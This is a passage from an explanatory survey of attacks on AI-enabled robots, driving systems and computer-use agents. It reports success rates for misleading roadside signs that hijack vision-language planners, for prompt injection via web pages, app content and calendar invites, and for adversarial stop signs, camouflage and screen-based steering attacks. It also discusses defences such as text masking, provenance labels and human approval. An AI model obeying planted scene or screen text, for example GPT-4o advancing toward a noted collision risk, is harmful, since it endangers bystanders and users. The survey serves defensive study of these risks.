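The attacker in their threat model could submit trial images and knew the task and the prompt, but had no access to the target model's internals. A second language model proposed short wordings, and an automatic search then picked the combination of wording and colours that worked best across several images. An attack succeeded if the target model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The team then tested the same signs on images not used in the search.

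| Task and model | No sign, new images | Sign, images used in the search | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Landing, InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

In the driving task, the weaker model, InternVL, gave the attacker's answer to a third of the new images when there was no sign (first column), so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. With GPT-4o, nearly all of the attack's success was due to the sign.

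UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), gives somewhat different figures: 81.8 percent for driving, 68.1 percent for drone landing and 95.5 percent for aerial tracking. All three appear in the paper's introduction, but only the driving figure matches the results in the paper's current version. Those results are 72.75 percent for landing with GPT-4o and 92.0 or 92.5 percent for tracking, depending on the model. The release also presents the driving figure as success "on driverless cars", although DriveLM was answering questions about recorded photographs of city streets.

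The researchers compared their signs with SceneTAP, an earlier method that writes misleading text for one known image. With GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded in 6.25 percent of landing images and 77 percent of tracking images. SceneTAP makes only one attempt at the text, while CHAI uses the target model's replies to refine its text, so some of the difference comes from how much each method searches. A sign the researchers tuned to a single landing image worked 84 percent of the time on that image but only 48 percent of the time on new ones.

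A conventional adversarial patch, an abstract pattern with no words, succeeded 10 percent of the time when it covered 5.5 percent of the landing image and 40 percent of the time when it covered 64 percent. This test used a third model, LLaVA, so it doesn't show exactly how much more effective words are. Still, few attackers could put up a patch that fills most of a drone's view.

Two further tests came closer to real operation. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign describing the dangerous roof as safe diverted it in 92 percent of runs. The team then put printed signs in a university corridor, in view of a small robot car. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command 87.8 percent of the time with the sign on another vehicle, 92.5 percent with the sign standing nearby, and 4.3 percent with no sign. InternVL did so 54.3 percent of the time with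 the sign on another vehicle, 42.1 percent with it nearby, and 17.4 percent with no sign.

In one of the corridor tests, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe, and told the car to proceed. The model had described the danger correctly, so better image recognition would not have helped.

Nobody tested a production vehicle, which would have other sensors and a planner that might overrule the model. Both models tested are now old. The results also depended on the sign's appearance. In one street scene, a sign with the same word on it failed in one set of colours and worked in another, and the researchers can't yet fully explain why. An attacker who gets only one try may therefore fail, but a designer who tests one sign and sees it fail has learned very little from that test.

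Bystanders may not be much protection either. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few people on the street can read.

### Other robots, and text that wastes time

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) reports much lower success rates. It ran 5,670 trials on object-sorting robots that used a vision-language model as the planner. The 20 attack texts gave directions through signs, redefined the task, claimed to come from someone in authority, or contradicted the user's command. They succeeded 27.0 percent of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. Texts that impersonated an authority or negated the command worked on all three models.

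The two studies are hard to compare, even though both used GPT-4o. In the CHAI study, Burbano and colleagues searched for the wording and colours that worked best on their targets, while the sorting study averaged over a fixed list of attacks that included weak ones. The sorting study's rates are therefore a better guide to what an unskilled prankster might achieve, and the CHAI rates are a better guide to what a patient attacker with access to the same model might achieve.

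In both studies the model wrote down a decision, and other software carried it out. A *vision-language-action model* turns images and a written instruction directly into movements. The same kind of text could in principle affect it, but success rates for planners don't apply to it, because its training and output are different. If there is no written plan, defenders also can't use a filter to check the plan for a stranger's orders before the robot moves.

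Some text causes harm by delaying a robot's decision, even if the decision itself stays the same. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in the scene that makes a model reason for longer than it needs to. Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a road, and a van 20 metres from the crossing is approaching at 30 km/h. The van will arrive in 2.4 seconds. If the model takes three seconds to report that the van is 20 metres away, the distance was correct when the image was taken, but the van has already reached the crossing.

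### When the scene is a screen

A *computer-use agent* operates a computer for its user. It takes a screenshot, a vision-language model decides what to click or type, and a program carries out that action and takes the next screenshot. The screen plays the same role for the agent as the street does for the robot, and people other than the user wrote much of what is on it.

Different people control different parts of a web page or app screen. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, lets its attacker control only the parts of a page that an outsider could legitimately fill, such as advertising slots and merchants' blocks. A separate paper, also called *MIRAGE* (2026), considers user-written content in mobile apps. The trust boundary therefore lies within the screenshot, between content from different sources. The browser or app usually has information about who supplied each part,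 but a screenshot gives the model only the pixels.

The mobile study tested five agents in ten apps, with eleven attacker goals, and every agent was vulnerable. Realistic-looking injected messages were no more likely to work than unrealistic ones, so a filter that looks for badly made fakes would not be enough. The study examined single steps, not whether an agent later corrected its mistake or what harm resulted. It also did not measure how often the agents made the same errors on clean screens, a comparison that was important for InternVL in the driving task.

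Manipulating a model's output is easier than causing an effect on the computer it controls. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed small optimised patches in screenshots and followed the effects through 600 cases. The attack succeeded in 84.5 percent of cases when measured by the model's output, but in 20.3 percent when measured by verified effects on the computer. An attack can fail after it has influenced the model because the model writes the attacker's command in a form that the next program can't parse, or clicks in the wrong place. A more reliable agent would make fewer of these mistakes, including when carrying out an attacker's command.

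Newer models have not always been safer. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), injected text on Amazon pages led Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to attempt the attacker's task in 5.6 percent of cases and complete it in 4.4 percent. The later Sonnet 3.7 attempted it in 47.8 percent and completed it in 31.7 percent. Agents that worked only through a browser typically attempted the attacker's task every time on three of the five sites tested.

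### Success rates and the number of attempts

An attacker who can send a thousand emails cares about the chance that at least one works. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, that chance is $1 - (1-p)^k$, as in the search for a vehicle that a model already misses.

Published figures are hard to interpret without $k$. The figures below all concern injected instructions, but only the graphical-interface rows specifically cover agents that work through a screen.

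| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
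| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 20.0% |

The first row is from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the next two are from VentureBeat, and the rest are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan is an outside security firm, but Anthropic published the comparison in which its own model came first. The tests differ, so the table can't show how much Claude improved between the first row and the fifth.

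For Opus 5, the formula predicts a success rate of about 3 percent within 15 attempts, close to the 2 percent observed. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, it predicts that an attack will almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts, but in about a fifth of cases none did. The attempts were evidently not independent, and some tasks seem to be much harder to hijack than others. The setting also made a large difference. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed even though no safeguards were in place.

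Developers have also improved the software around the model. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0 percent for the model alone to 1.4 percent. These rates are shares of all attacks, so they don't measure how many environments had at least one successful attack.

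The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound may not apply to real attackers, who don't choose their attacks at random. Even so, the result is much better than those for the browser agents in *VPI-Bench*.

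Outside researchers still got injections to work. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity demonstrated them against five AI browsers and browser assistants, using calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the researchers used one invitation to take over a whole PC through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. The researchers also made the Claude extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. Google was the only company to fix everything Zenity reported. The demonstrations did not include success rates, so the rate per attempt may be low, but they show how much an attacker can gain from one success.

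### Separating what the robot sees from what it should do

The most direct defence is to have the robot treat text in the scene as observations, not as instructions. A developer can specify this in the prompt or train the model to do it. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, a warning in the prompt stopped 75 to 100 percent of attacks, depending on the model. A two-stage verification stopped 85 to 100 percent, and covering all the text before the model processed the image stopped every attack. An attacker who knew about the first two defences could look for wording that gets past them. Changing the wording doesn't help if the text is covered, but the attacker might find writing that the covering software fails to detect.

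The study warns that its defences may impair tasks in which the robot has to read labels, and the delivery robot has many such tasks. For example, a notice may direct pedestrians to the other side of the road because a crane is working overhead. A robot that ignored all text would be immune to injection, but it would also miss warnings like this one and sometimes drive into hazards such as wet concrete. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of self-driving cars struggling with roadworkers who use signs to direct traffic.

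Treating a posted notice as an observation rather than an instruction does little to protect a robot from false notices. "Pavement closed" is a statement about the world, and the robot should reroute if it is true. But a prankster can write it as easily as a city engineer can, so a robot that correctly ignores instructions in notices may still reroute because it treats a false statement as true.

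Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and mission. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* also argues for using context, giving the example of a robot deciding whether a crossing is safe to use. This is a sensible goal, but it is hard to leave the judgement to the model, because in the corridor test GPT-4o took the context into account and identified the risk of a collision but still followed the sign.

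A simpler rule is to let text make the delivery robot more cautious but never less. The robot could then treat a crossing as closed because of a notice, even if the map and other sensors indicate that it is safe, but it would ignore a notice saying that an unsafe crossing is open. This would hinder someone who wants to cause a collision. It would do little against the prankster and the thief, who want the robot to stop or take another route.

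### Checking who wrote it

On a computer, the system can often find out who wrote a text. The mobile *MIRAGE* study recommends defences that use the app's own knowledge of which areas users can write to. The system could then label a product review as written by a stranger before passing it to the agent, or prevent the agent from taking instructions from that part of the screen. A labelled review can still be false, and an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account.

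Burbano and colleagues explain that authentication requires a known set of people who may give instructions, such as the members of a household with a smart speaker. On the street, a delivery robot has to respond to a police officer or roadworker it has never encountered. The company operating the robot could ask the council for a list of planned closures and check road closure notices against it, but the list wouldn't include emergency closures, such as those for a burst water main. UC Santa Cruz says the group plans to explore ways of authenticating text instructions.

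### Asking for approval

A system can also ask a person for approval before it acts on something it has read. Google's command-line assistant did not do this in Trail of Bits' demonstration. A computer-use agent might ask before sending an email, making a payment or changing a password. The request should show the actual recipient or amount, because an attacker who controls the model's output may also influence how the model summarises the action.

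Requiring a remote operator's approval is less convenient for a robot waiting to cross a road, because nobody will examine every crossing carefully. The designer could run the model twice on each scene, once with all the text covered, and consult the operator only when the text changes the decision. Most crossings would then need no approval. Genuine notices would also trigger the check, and the operator would have to judge from a photograph whether the council had put up the notice.

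## When does a wrong perception become a wrong decision?

When Liu and colleagues attacked computer-use agents with patches on the screen, the patches changed the model's output far more often than they changed anything on the computer. Cars and robots show a similar gap, though for different reasons. A driving system describes the scene many times a second, and the software that turns those descriptions into movement compares them, stores some and discards others. This processing can remove an error or make it larger.

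### Between the description and the wheels

Suppose the delivery robot is waiting at a kerb, and its model misses the approaching van in one image. The model's output usually goes next to a *tracker*, which links detections of the same object in successive images. A typical tracker starts a track only after $H$ detections in a row and deletes it only after $R$ misses in a row. If the van already has a track and $R$ is 6, the tracker keeps the track despite the single miss. If $H$ is 4, a false obstacle that appears in only one image never reaches the planner.

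The two rules affect a hiding attack in opposite ways. Suppose an attack hides the van in 90 percent of images, independently each time. If the van already has a track, the model misses it in all of the next six images with probability $0.9^6$, or 53 percent. With $R$ at 40, or two seconds at 20 images a second, the chance that it misses the van in all of the next 40 is about 1.5 percent. If the attack instead begins before the van has a track, the rule for starting one helps the attacker. Over 50 images the model would detect the van about five times, but the chance of four detections in a row is below 1 percent.

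Many systems then predict where each tracked object will go, which can amplify an error. If the van's reported position drifts sideways by 25 centimetres between two descriptions half a second apart, the van seems to be moving sideways at half a metre per second. If the system assumes this motion will continue, it predicts that the van will be 1.5 metres further to the side after three seconds.

The planner reduces all this to a few possible actions, so most errors don't change what the robot does. Suppose the robot may cross only if no vehicle will arrive within eight seconds. A van 20 metres away at 30 km/h would have to appear at least 67 metres away before the robot crossed in front of it. If the van were 66 metres away at the same speed, an error of one metre would be enough to make the robot cross.

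Finally, a controller turns the plan into motor commands. If it issues 20 commands a second, one wrong command lasts a twentieth of a second, and a robot at walking pace moves about 7 centimetres before the next command can correct it. A single wrong *unlock* command, however, opens the compartment, and the thief can take the parcel before the next command.

### Stop signs and braking distance

Researchers need a *closed-loop test* to measure these effects together, one in which the system's actions change what it perceives next, as they do on the road. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran one for altered stop signs, the best-known kind of hiding attack. They printed signs from published attacks, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They then measured the share of frames in which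 each of four detectors found the sign at each distance, and drove a simulated car whose software detected the sign at those rates. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and ordinary controllers. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign, although the most effective one had an average success rate of 71 percent against its detector. The car has to be tracking the sign by the time it reaches its braking distance,

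$$b = \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its deceleration. At 30 mph, with firm braking at 6 m/s², this is 15 metres. A 2019 attack by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues hid the sign in 53 percent of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90 percent of frames. The tracker therefore had the sign before the car needed to brake.

The 71 percent figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, including five beyond 20 metres where that detector never found even an unaltered sign. The attack's average across the four nearer ranges was about 35 percent. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

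Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances between where the detector first finds the sign and where the car can no longer stop in time. The table shows the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line, at the speeds where it always obeyed an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
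| Jia and colleagues' 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| The same, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues' 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| The same, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| The same, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

With the redesign, YOLO v5 failed to detect the sign in 62 percent of frames, up from 41 percent. At 35 mph, that moderate increase took the attack from never working to always working. A designer who knows only the average over frames can't tell whether a system is above or below such a threshold.

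The zeros in the third column also depend on how hard the car brakes. A further test at 35 mph used tracker settings from Apollo and from Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system. Under the original attack on YOLO v5, the car never ran the sign when it braked firmly, but with gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², it did so in 20 percent of trials with Apollo's settings and 50 percent with Autoware.AI's. The stickers may not have caused all of those violations, because gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and at that distance YOLO v5 found even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames.

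Pedestrians were easier to hide than signs. An older attack, a T-shirt with a printed pattern, caused collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs on average in its original form and in 82 percent after it was redesigned. With YOLO v3 as the detector, the original T-shirt caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 80 percent of runs at 35 mph. Braking distance roughly doubles between those speeds, which leaves much less road to detect the person in.

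The tests assumed an attacker who knew the detector's internals, and they did not include driving a real car toward a sign. The simulation also treated missed detections of the sign as random and independent from frame to frame. Real misses tend to come in runs because light and viewing angle change gradually, and a tracker deletes an object after a run of misses. The simulation may therefore have underestimated the effect of the hiding attacks.

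### Signs that stay in memory

A tracker normally drops an object within about three seconds of losing it, but some cars keep traffic signs in memory for much longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four commercial car models they tested still treated the sign as present, and cleared a stop sign from the display only after the car had passed that spot. The researchers call this *spatial memorisation*.

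With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed every time the system could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are $n$ chances, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$ independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{hiding}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, the hiding attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time and the appearing attack almost always. For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, the figures are about 3 and 97 percent. Two attacks with the same success rate per frame can therefore have very different effects on the car.

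Real frames are correlated, which narrows this difference. Suppose an attack works throughout the approach on nine days out of ten, and glare makes it fail throughout on the tenth. Then $p$ is still 0.9, but the hiding attack and the appearing attack both succeed 90 percent of the time, however large $n$ is. If success in one frame makes success in the next more likely, then for $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$ the hiding attack succeeds between 35 and 90 percent of the time, and the appearing attack between 90 and nearly 100 percent.

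Wang and colleagues turned the calculation into two metrics that researchers can apply to ordinary test data. Let $D$ be the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the time the system needs to store a detection. The car then has $D/(vt)$ chances. If the tester divides the approach into $k$ equal stretches and measures the attack's success rate $p_i$ in each, the metrics are

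$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i^{\,D/(kvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-p_i)^{\,D/(kvt)},$$

the first for hiding attacks and the second for appearing attacks. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50 percent. Its SysHA is 0, since the system stores the sign in the far half, and its SysAA is 100 percent.

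Speed matters in this formula. If $D$ is 30 metres and $t$ is one second, a car at 30 mph has about two chances to store a sign, while a robot at walking pace has 20. With $p = 0.9$ in every stretch, a hiding attack would succeed about 79 percent of the time against the car and 12 percent against the robot. It is therefore hard to hide a sign from a slow machine with a long memory but easy to fool it with a false one, which would suit the prankster in the case of the delivery robot.

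The researchers used the metrics to reassess published hiding attacks on stop signs, each tested on the detector it was made for:

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues had also published an appearing attack. Its frame-level success rate was only about a third of their hiding attack's, but its SysAA was 87.6 percent, nearly double the hiding attack's SysHA. When they transferred both attacks to six other detectors, the appearing attack scored 64.2 percent and the hiding attack 12.4 percent.

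These figures depend on a guess about $t$. The car experiments showed only that one second is long enough, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At the lower end, a car at 30 mph has about 45 chances in 30 metres, and the formula treats them as independent even though they are successive video frames, which lowers SysHA. The ranking of appearing above hiding is much more reliable than the exact percentages, because it follows from the memory itself.

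### What commercial cars did

The same team tested published hiding attacks on the four commercial cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, giving five functions to attack. The researchers used three transfer attacks and prepared each on two detectors of their own. They tried each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector and function three times, at 5 mph in sunshine on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

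The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of one car, and no attack succeeded against that car's speed-limit function.

The published rates predicted poorly which attack would work. One of the two successes used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had a reported transfer rate of 18.9 percent in the original paper. Jia and colleagues' attack, with a reported rate of 89.8 percent, failed on every car. The difference between 6.67 and 51.6 percent also combines the effects of two changes. The cars had unfamiliar models, and Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign, whereas researchers usually count frames.

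They suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low rate. On six research detectors, their metric reduced the average transfer rate from 39.1 to 12.6 percent, which is closer to the result on the cars. But the individual cars don't fit this explanation well. The only model without the memory resisted every attack, so memory can't have protected it, and the only model that was fooled by any attack had the memory. A simpler explanation, that most of the patterns did not transfer to the cars' models at all, fits the results at least as well.

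Three runs per combination is also very few. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The low speed favoured the cars too. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph, so it had many more chances to detect each sign than it would have on a road.

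The team did not test the cars against appearing attacks, which memory makes easier. A phantom stop sign on a billboard would need to last only long enough for the car to store it. The commercial results are fairly reassuring about stickers that hide signs, but they don't show how the same cars would respond to false signs.

### Attacks that begin with the decision

Early attackers made a detector fail and hoped the car would do something dangerous. In two papers from 2026, the attacker instead chooses a movement for the car and works back to an image that would produce it.

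*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to steer a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives ahead of the car with a screen on the back of their own vehicle. A rear-facing camera records how the car responds, and software switches between prepared images that each push the car's steering in a particular direction. If the car drifts back towards its own route, the software shows an image with a stronger effect.

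The attack was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on two models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Each model ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack succeeded less often over longer distances because the victim's own navigation kept steering it back. Across the two models, it worked 25 times out of 26 on routes with one junction and 20 times out of 26 on routes with three.

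About a quarter of the image changes did not turn the steering in the intended direction, but the attack usually reached its goal because the attacker could see each failure and correct it. A sticker has to work without this adjustment, so unreliable effects on individual frames protect much less against a screen than against a sticker.

The hijacked cars did not drive noticeably worse than the same cars on the same routes without interference. They ran no red lights and braked hard less often, but they committed two violations at five stop signs because they stopped behind the attacker and did not stop again at the line. A safety monitor that looks only for swerving or sudden braking would probably miss the attack.

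The main tests assume that the attacker has the weights of the victim's model, but not its live outputs or planned route. In a further test on four routes, the researchers made images on one version of a model and used them against two related versions with somewhat different designs. One followed the attacker's route to the end every time, and the other completed between 79 and 100 percent of it. These results favour the attacker, but related versions of one model are an easy case for a transfer attack.

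The physical test was indoors, with a small remote-controlled car and a phone as the screen. The car's instructions were always to go straight. In one room, the images turned its wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and later 13.1 degrees to the right, compared with 1.4 degrees without an image. The test shows that the images can steer a small car through a real camera, but it didn't involve a destination or a road. Even in simulation, heavy rain or low sun weakened the attack. It would also help to repeat the simulated routes with the same vehicle ahead and its screen off, since some driving models may tend to follow whatever is in front.

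*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that covers a vehicle with a fixed pattern and needs no screen or adjustment. As a passing car's viewing angle changes, the car's detector places the patterned vehicle a little further towards the car's lane in each frame. The tracker passes on this steady drift as motion, and the prediction software predicts that the vehicle will cut in. The planner then brakes, which could happen even if the patterned vehicle is parked.

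The false displacement averaged 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in three successive frames, across two kinds of vehicle and three detectors. The resulting error in the vehicle's predicted path averaged about 3 metres, roughly six times the largest displacement. One experiment suggests that the drift's steadiness matters more than its size. Removing the part of the design that made the drift regular reduced the final displacement by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres, but reduced the attack's success rate with one set of driving software by more than half, from 57.5 to 26.7 percent. A tracker that smooths out erratic errors gives little protection against an error that looks like ordinary movement.

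The abstract reports a success rate of up to 87.5 percent, counting braking at 3 m/s² or more as success. That figure comes from eight scenes with a van, which were also used to design the pattern. On scenes not used to design it, the success rate averaged 55.3 percent with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62.2 percent with another. These rates are still high for a fixed pattern, and they are a better estimate of what an attacker could expect in a new place.

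The attacker has to know the detector's internals. When Ju and colleagues used a pattern against a detector it was not made for, the final displacement was at most 0.13 metres, probably too little to matter. In their threat model, the attacker does not know the later software. But they use a planner to choose the most harmful direction of drift, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar planner might do somewhat worse.

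In all of these tests, the researchers added the pattern to existing footage from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and ran the software on the result. They did not use a real painted vehicle. The tests were also not closed-loop, because the recording continued in the same way whether or not the software braked. In traffic, the viewing angle that produces the illusion would change as soon as the car braked, which might end the braking early or prolong it.

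### Code that combines several models

Most of the systems described so far have one model whose output goes to conventional software, but commercial products often contain several models that use one another's outputs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed systems with millions of users by a team, mostly at Microsoft, that had full access to the software and the models. The vulnerabilities were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

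If the first model in a chain fails to reject an invalid input, the models after it work on data unlike anything they were designed for. An ordinary invalid input makes their behaviour unpredictable, which can reveal information useful to an attacker. A malicious one may let the attacker control the result.

The delivery robot could easily have a flaw like this. Suppose one model finds the doorway in the camera image, and a second compares it with the customer's photograph and returns a score. A programmer has to decide what happens when the first model finds no doorway. If the code treats a missing score as a pass, so that deliveries still work in fog, a thief can remove one of the three checks for *unlock* by covering the cameras. Reading the code might reveal this mistake, but testing either model with adversarial examples wouldn't, because both models would have worked as intended.

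The audit also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system and all of a model's parameters. The researchers suggest that a system should stop accepting inputs after several wrong ones, much as a phone locks after several wrong codes. This limit suits the robot's *unlock* decision better than its decisions in traffic, since a robot halfway across a road can't stop accepting camera images.

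In video, they noticed that physical attacks were unstable, with a model's output close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others. They therefore proposed treating inconsistency over time as a possible sign of an attack. Ju and colleagues later designed their camouflage to cause errors that were consistent from frame to frame.

Evtimov and colleagues do not name the products or say how many flaws they found, so readers cannot tell from their account how common such flaws are. Their work also predates the use of language models in many perception systems, but their main finding probably still applies, because systems with more models need more code to combine them.

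### Do end-to-end driving models remove the buffers?

An *end-to-end driving model* turns sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands, without first producing a list of objects for separate software to track. Both models that Sun and colleagues hijacked are end-to-end. Because these systems have no separate tracker, an engineer cannot raise $R$ from 6 to 40 or add a rule that a detected stop sign stays in force until the car has passed it.

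Some protection against perception errors remains. In both models, a conventional controller still turns the planned path into steering and acceleration, and the car's weight smooths out brief errors. The navigation system also keeps supplying the intended route, which is why the hijacked cars tended to return to it. A model that receives several successive images could learn to discount a sudden change, much as a tracker does. Engineers have to test for that behaviour because they can't read it from a setting.

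In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop simulation. They disturbed the camera images but no other sensor data. One disturbance imitated the blur that sound can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser, another imitated coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint patterns that detectors mistake for objects. The attacker did not know the models' internals and wanted only to disrupt the driving. In the worst case the driving score fell by 99 percent, and even intermittent disturbances caused severe failures.

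A 99 percent fall in the driving score could mean a series of crashes or a car that barely moved. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but does both of those things scores 35 out of 100, while one that halts safely after the first 11 metres of the 1,130-metre test route scores about 1. For the delivery robot, crashing and stopping would serve quite different attackers. The result also comes from only one route.

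The results don't show that end-to-end models are easier to attack than systems with separate parts. Ju and colleagues' camouflage and the redesigned stop signs both worked against systems with trackers, predictors and planners. None of these experiments tested the same attack on both kinds of system on the same routes. A fair comparison would do that in a closed loop, give the attacker equal knowledge of each system, and report collisions separately from unnecessary stops.

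## What does an attack cost, and what do real attackers do?

The experiments described so far show what researchers can make a car or a robot do when that is their job, but a real attacker, such as a parcel thief, has to decide whether the attack is worth the trouble. The *work factor* of an attack is the time, money, skill and risk it requires. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) start from the view that an attacker with enough resources can defeat any system. On that view, a defence is worth having if it makes the attack slower or more expensive, or makes failure worse for the attacker.

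The work factor has six parts:

| Part | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Skill in machine learning, optics, radio or the target's business | Timing false pulses to match a lidar's scan |
| Knowledge of the model | Its parameters, or a similar model to practise on | The detector internals used to redesign the stop-sign attacks |
| Equipment | Materials and devices | About 22 cents for printed eyeglass frames, a few hundred dollars for a projected phantom |
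| Access | A way to reach the input channel | Touching a lens in order to scratch it |
| Trials | Attempts that reveal what works | Test images sent to the same commercial model that a robot uses |
| Risk of being caught | Willingness to face the consequences | Standing at a kerb with a laser while the robot's cameras record |

One part can often stand in for another. An attacker who doesn't know the model can learn about it through trials, though these take time and may attract attention. The attacker also pays some of the costs only once. Suppose a thief develops a method and uses it $N$ times. It pays if

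$$pV > \frac{S}{N} + c + qJ,$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $V$ is what a success is worth. $S$ is the cost of developing the method, $c$ is the cost of each attempt, $q$ is the chance of being caught on each attempt, and $J$ is what being caught would cost the thief.

If a parcel is worth £100 and a method of stealing it works half the time, $pV$ is £50. If each attempt costs £5 and carries a 2 percent chance of a £1,000 penalty, the running costs are £25 per attempt. A thief who spent £1,000 worth of time on the method would break even after 40 attempts. If better recording by the robot raised the chance of being caught to 5 percent, the running costs would rise to £55 per attempt, and the method would lose money however often the thief used it.

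Few attackers do this calculation, and the prankster isn't after money, but it explains why an unreliable method deters people. Most published sign attacks failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested, so anyone who copied one would face a low $p$, even before counting expenses.

### Queries, days and people

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack in *queries*, the inputs that an attacker submits to the target model. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which that measure was misleading. Contestants received ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They had to alter each page's code so that seven detectors all gave it a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how the page looked in a browser. After each query they saw the exact probability.

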